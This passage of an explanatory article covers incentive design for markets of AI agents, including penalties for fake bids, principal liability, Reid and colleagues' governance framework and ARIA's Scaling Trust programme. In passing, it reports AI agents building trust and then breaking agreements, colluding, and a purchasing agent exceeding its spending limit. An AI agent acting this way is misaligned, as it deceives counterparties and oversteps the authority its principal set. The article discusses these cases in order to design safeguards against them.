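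For some distributions of buyers' values, no fine is large enough to deter fake bids. Suppose the chance that a buyer's value exceeds *x* dollars is 1/*x*. Any fixed price earns $1 on average, because a price ten times as high finds a buyer a tenth as often. The operator can commit to ten widely spaced fake bids and disclose only those below the buyer's bid. The buyer pays the highest of these, and the operator's expected revenue is at least $9.90, almost as much as from ten separate sales. The operator can also set the fake bids so high that it expects to pay no more than 10 cents in fines. This hardly matters for a slot at a crossroads, but it might for agents that bid on rare and very valuable contracts.

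An auction that lets several cars cross at once is also harder to protect. *Credibility Trilemma in Polymatroidal Service Markets* (2026) reports that later researchers extended the fines to sales with several winners, but only when every full set of winners is the same size and other requirements are met. An intersection breaks the size requirement when one long lorry blocks two cars that could have crossed together.

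Commit-and-reveal can also hurt honest bidders. If a car loses its radio connection after committing, it forfeits its deposit. Revealing the bids also shows every company what the others bid, so A can check whether B kept a promise not to bid.

### How large a penalty has to be

Fines for undisclosed bids are easy to apply because everybody can see that a bid is missing. For most other kinds of cheating, the protocol catches only some offenders. Suppose a company gains *G* from a false report, the protocol detects the lie with probability *q*, and the company then pays a penalty *F*. On average, lying earns it

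*G* − *qF*,

which is negative only if *qF* is greater than *G*. With a gain of $4 and detection in one case out of five, the penalty must exceed $20. If the protocol also takes back the $4 from companies it catches, a penalty above $16 is enough.

The same calculation can apply to the operator. If an inspector checks one auction in a hundred and always recognises a fake bid, the penalty for each one found must be more than $24 to deter an operator that would gain 24 cents by overcharging A.

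Wrongful penalties weaken deterrence because they make honesty costly too. If the protocol wrongly penalizes an honest company with probability *f*, that company loses *fF* on average. Lying is then unprofitable only if

(*q* − *f*)*F* > *G*.

The table applies this to a gain of $4.

| Lies detected | Honest reports penalized | Penalty must exceed | Average cost to an honest company per report |
|---|---|---|---|
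| 20% | 0% | $20.00 | $0 |
| 20% | 2% | $22.22 | $0.44 |
| 20% | 7% | $30.77 | $2.15 |
| 95% | 2% | $4.30 | $0.09 |

An honest company that saves 40 cents per trip by taking part will leave a protocol with the error rates in the second row but stay in one with those in the last row. So an operator can't make up for weak detection just by raising fines. It can offer appeals to reduce wrongful penalties, but some guilty companies will win theirs too.

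Raising a fine above what a company can pay doesn't make it a stronger deterrent. If a van's owner has only $10, a fine of $20 is no worse than one of $10, and the protocol must detect more than 40% of lies to deter one that would gain the owner $4. A deposit of just over $20 would solve this, but it would keep out honest owners who can't spare the money.

Exclusion is an alternative way to deter companies that plan to stay in the city. If taking part saves a company 40 cents per trip and it expects to make 100 more trips, losing access costs it $40. But exclusion doesn't deter a company that is about to leave, and revoking a vehicle's certificates achieves little if the owner can register it again under another name.

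The gain from cheating also varies. Reid and colleagues describe agents that build up trust and then break an agreement when the stakes are highest. If the protocol detects one lie in five, a $21 penalty deters only lies worth up to $4.20. A company could therefore behave honestly for months and cheat on the one day when a false report is worth $400. To prevent this, deposits would have to grow with the value of the transaction.

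### Holding the principal responsible

All these calculations assume that the penalty affects somebody who can change the agent's behaviour. Reid and colleagues point out that an AI agent can't be sanctioned the way an employee can, and that threats of dismissal or liability don't work on agents with temporary identities. The penalty therefore has to fall on the principal.

The principal may not have ordered the cheating or even known about it. If it had to pay only for lies it ordered, it could profit from other lies by not checking what its agent did. This is a particular danger with collusion, which usually benefits the company whose agent takes part. Making the principal pay whether or not it knew gives it a reason to test the agent, limit the agent's authority and replace a model that lies.

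But one flaw can affect every copy of an agent. A mistake about a rule in a fleet's software could lead to thousands of claims on the same day, far more than one human driver could cause by misunderstanding the same rule. Even a large company might be unable to pay them all.

Reid and colleagues leave it to lawyers and regulators to work out how existing law applies to agents. They identify two especially difficult cases. In one, many reasonable actions add up to a harm that no single party caused. In the other, an agent keeps running after it has lost any connection to a principal. Companies can divide liability among themselves by contract, but a contract between two fleet operators doesn't bind a pedestrian injured by one of their vehicles.

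### Agreements between organisations

The framework that Reid and colleagues published for the Australian government in August 2026 distinguishes three situations: one organisation controls all the agents, several organisations accept common rules, or agents meet on the open internet without common rules. For organisations that share rules, such as a road operator and the fleets that use its crossing, Reid and colleagues propose a contract between the principals covering their obligations, liability and disputes, and shared technical systems for messages, identity and monitoring.

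Records show why both are necessary. Suppose the taxi misses its slot and its company blames the operator for changing the time. Each side has its own log and could have altered it. Reid and colleagues would combine the participants' signed records in a shared log that makes tampering evident. Each entry could, for example, include a hash of the previous one, so that changing an old entry would break its link to the next. If the log contains the operator's signed message and the taxi's signed reply, neither side can later claim that they had agreed on a different time. A sensor would still have to show when the taxi arrived.

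Accurate records don't settle every dispute. In one of the framework's examples, a buyer's agent orders coffee on a form that lists the date as 03-07-2026 and the quantity as 18. The buyer expects 18 bags on 7 March, but the supplier plans to deliver 18 crates on 3 July. Both logs contain the same order, and neither agent lied. The contract therefore has to define dates and units in advance. Reid and colleagues also want it to name arbitrators, set standards of evidence and allow time to cancel valuable deals.

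They suggest similar protection against agents that exceed their authority, like the purchasing agent that closed a deal above its new $10,000 limit. The agent could ask its principal for confirmation just before the final commitment, and a cooling-off period would give the principal time to withdraw. A protocol could also make a deal binding only if the seller's agent had checked a current, signed statement of the buyer's limit. A seller that skipped the check would bear the risk. Cooling-off periods suit purchases of computer servers but not slots at a crossroads, because nobody can undo a crossing.

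Reid and colleagues recommend automatic limits or pauses when agents use too much of a shared resource, with the exact triggers kept hidden so that agents can't exploit them. This secrecy makes it harder to hold the operator to account, because participants can't tell whether the operator paused everyone for a good reason or to protect a favoured company. Commit-and-reveal could help here too. The operator could combine the triggers with a random number and publish a hash of the result in advance, then disclose the triggers and the number to an auditor after a pause.

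Reid and colleagues draw on existing research and industry interviews but don't test how well the proposed controls work together. Some of the parts they describe don't exist yet. They write that no reputation system in use both resists Sybil attacks and corrects for agents' tendency to pass on more praise than criticism. Agents on the open internet also have no widely trusted body to issue identities.

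### Contracts without a central operator

ARIA's Scaling Trust programme, which has a budget of nearly £50 million, aims to let agents make and enforce agreements without an intermediary. In one of its examples, a delivery vehicle's agent pays residents' agents a two-pence pollution fee for using their street. A contract for such a small sum would cost too much to draw up today, but agents might do it cheaply. In another example, a borrower shares financial records with a lender and receives proof that the lender has deleted them.

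ARIA divides the work of such an agent into four parts. The agent turns its user's loosely stated wishes into precise security requirements and negotiates common requirements with the other side. It then selects or designs a protocol that meets them, and gives the user a report they can verify.

The programme relies on cryptography and secure hardware, which could also restrain a dishonest road operator. With the right cryptography, the operator could prove that it had calculated the price correctly without disclosing the losing bids, which would avoid one drawback of commit-and-reveal. Secure hardware could show bidders which program had run the auction. ARIA considers the hardware practical now but less secure, and the cryptography still impractical for many uses. Neither would reveal that a bidder was the operator under another name, so the auction would still need identity checks or fines.

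An agreement without an intermediary can also depend on facts outside the computer. Software could automatically transfer the taxi company's deposit if the taxi arrived late, but it would need the arrival time from a source both sides trust, such as a sensor.

By December 2026, ARIA had published plans and funded early research, but its main test had not begun. Short exploratory projects ran from December 2025 to February 2026, including one at the University of Cambridge on verifiable supply-chain data. ARIA's *Scaling Trust call for proposals* (2026) then offered grants of £100,000 to £3 million for tools and fundamental research.

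The main test will take place in the Arena, a physical site in the UK where agents will run organisations in a small economy, make payments, operate machines and sell real products. ARIA first planned to open it in the third quarter of 2026 but now expects early 2027. Some teams will compete to run successful organisations, while others will earn rewards for finding and demonstrating weaknesses. These rewards matter because a company that discovers a weakness in a working protocol may earn more by exploiting it than by reporting it.
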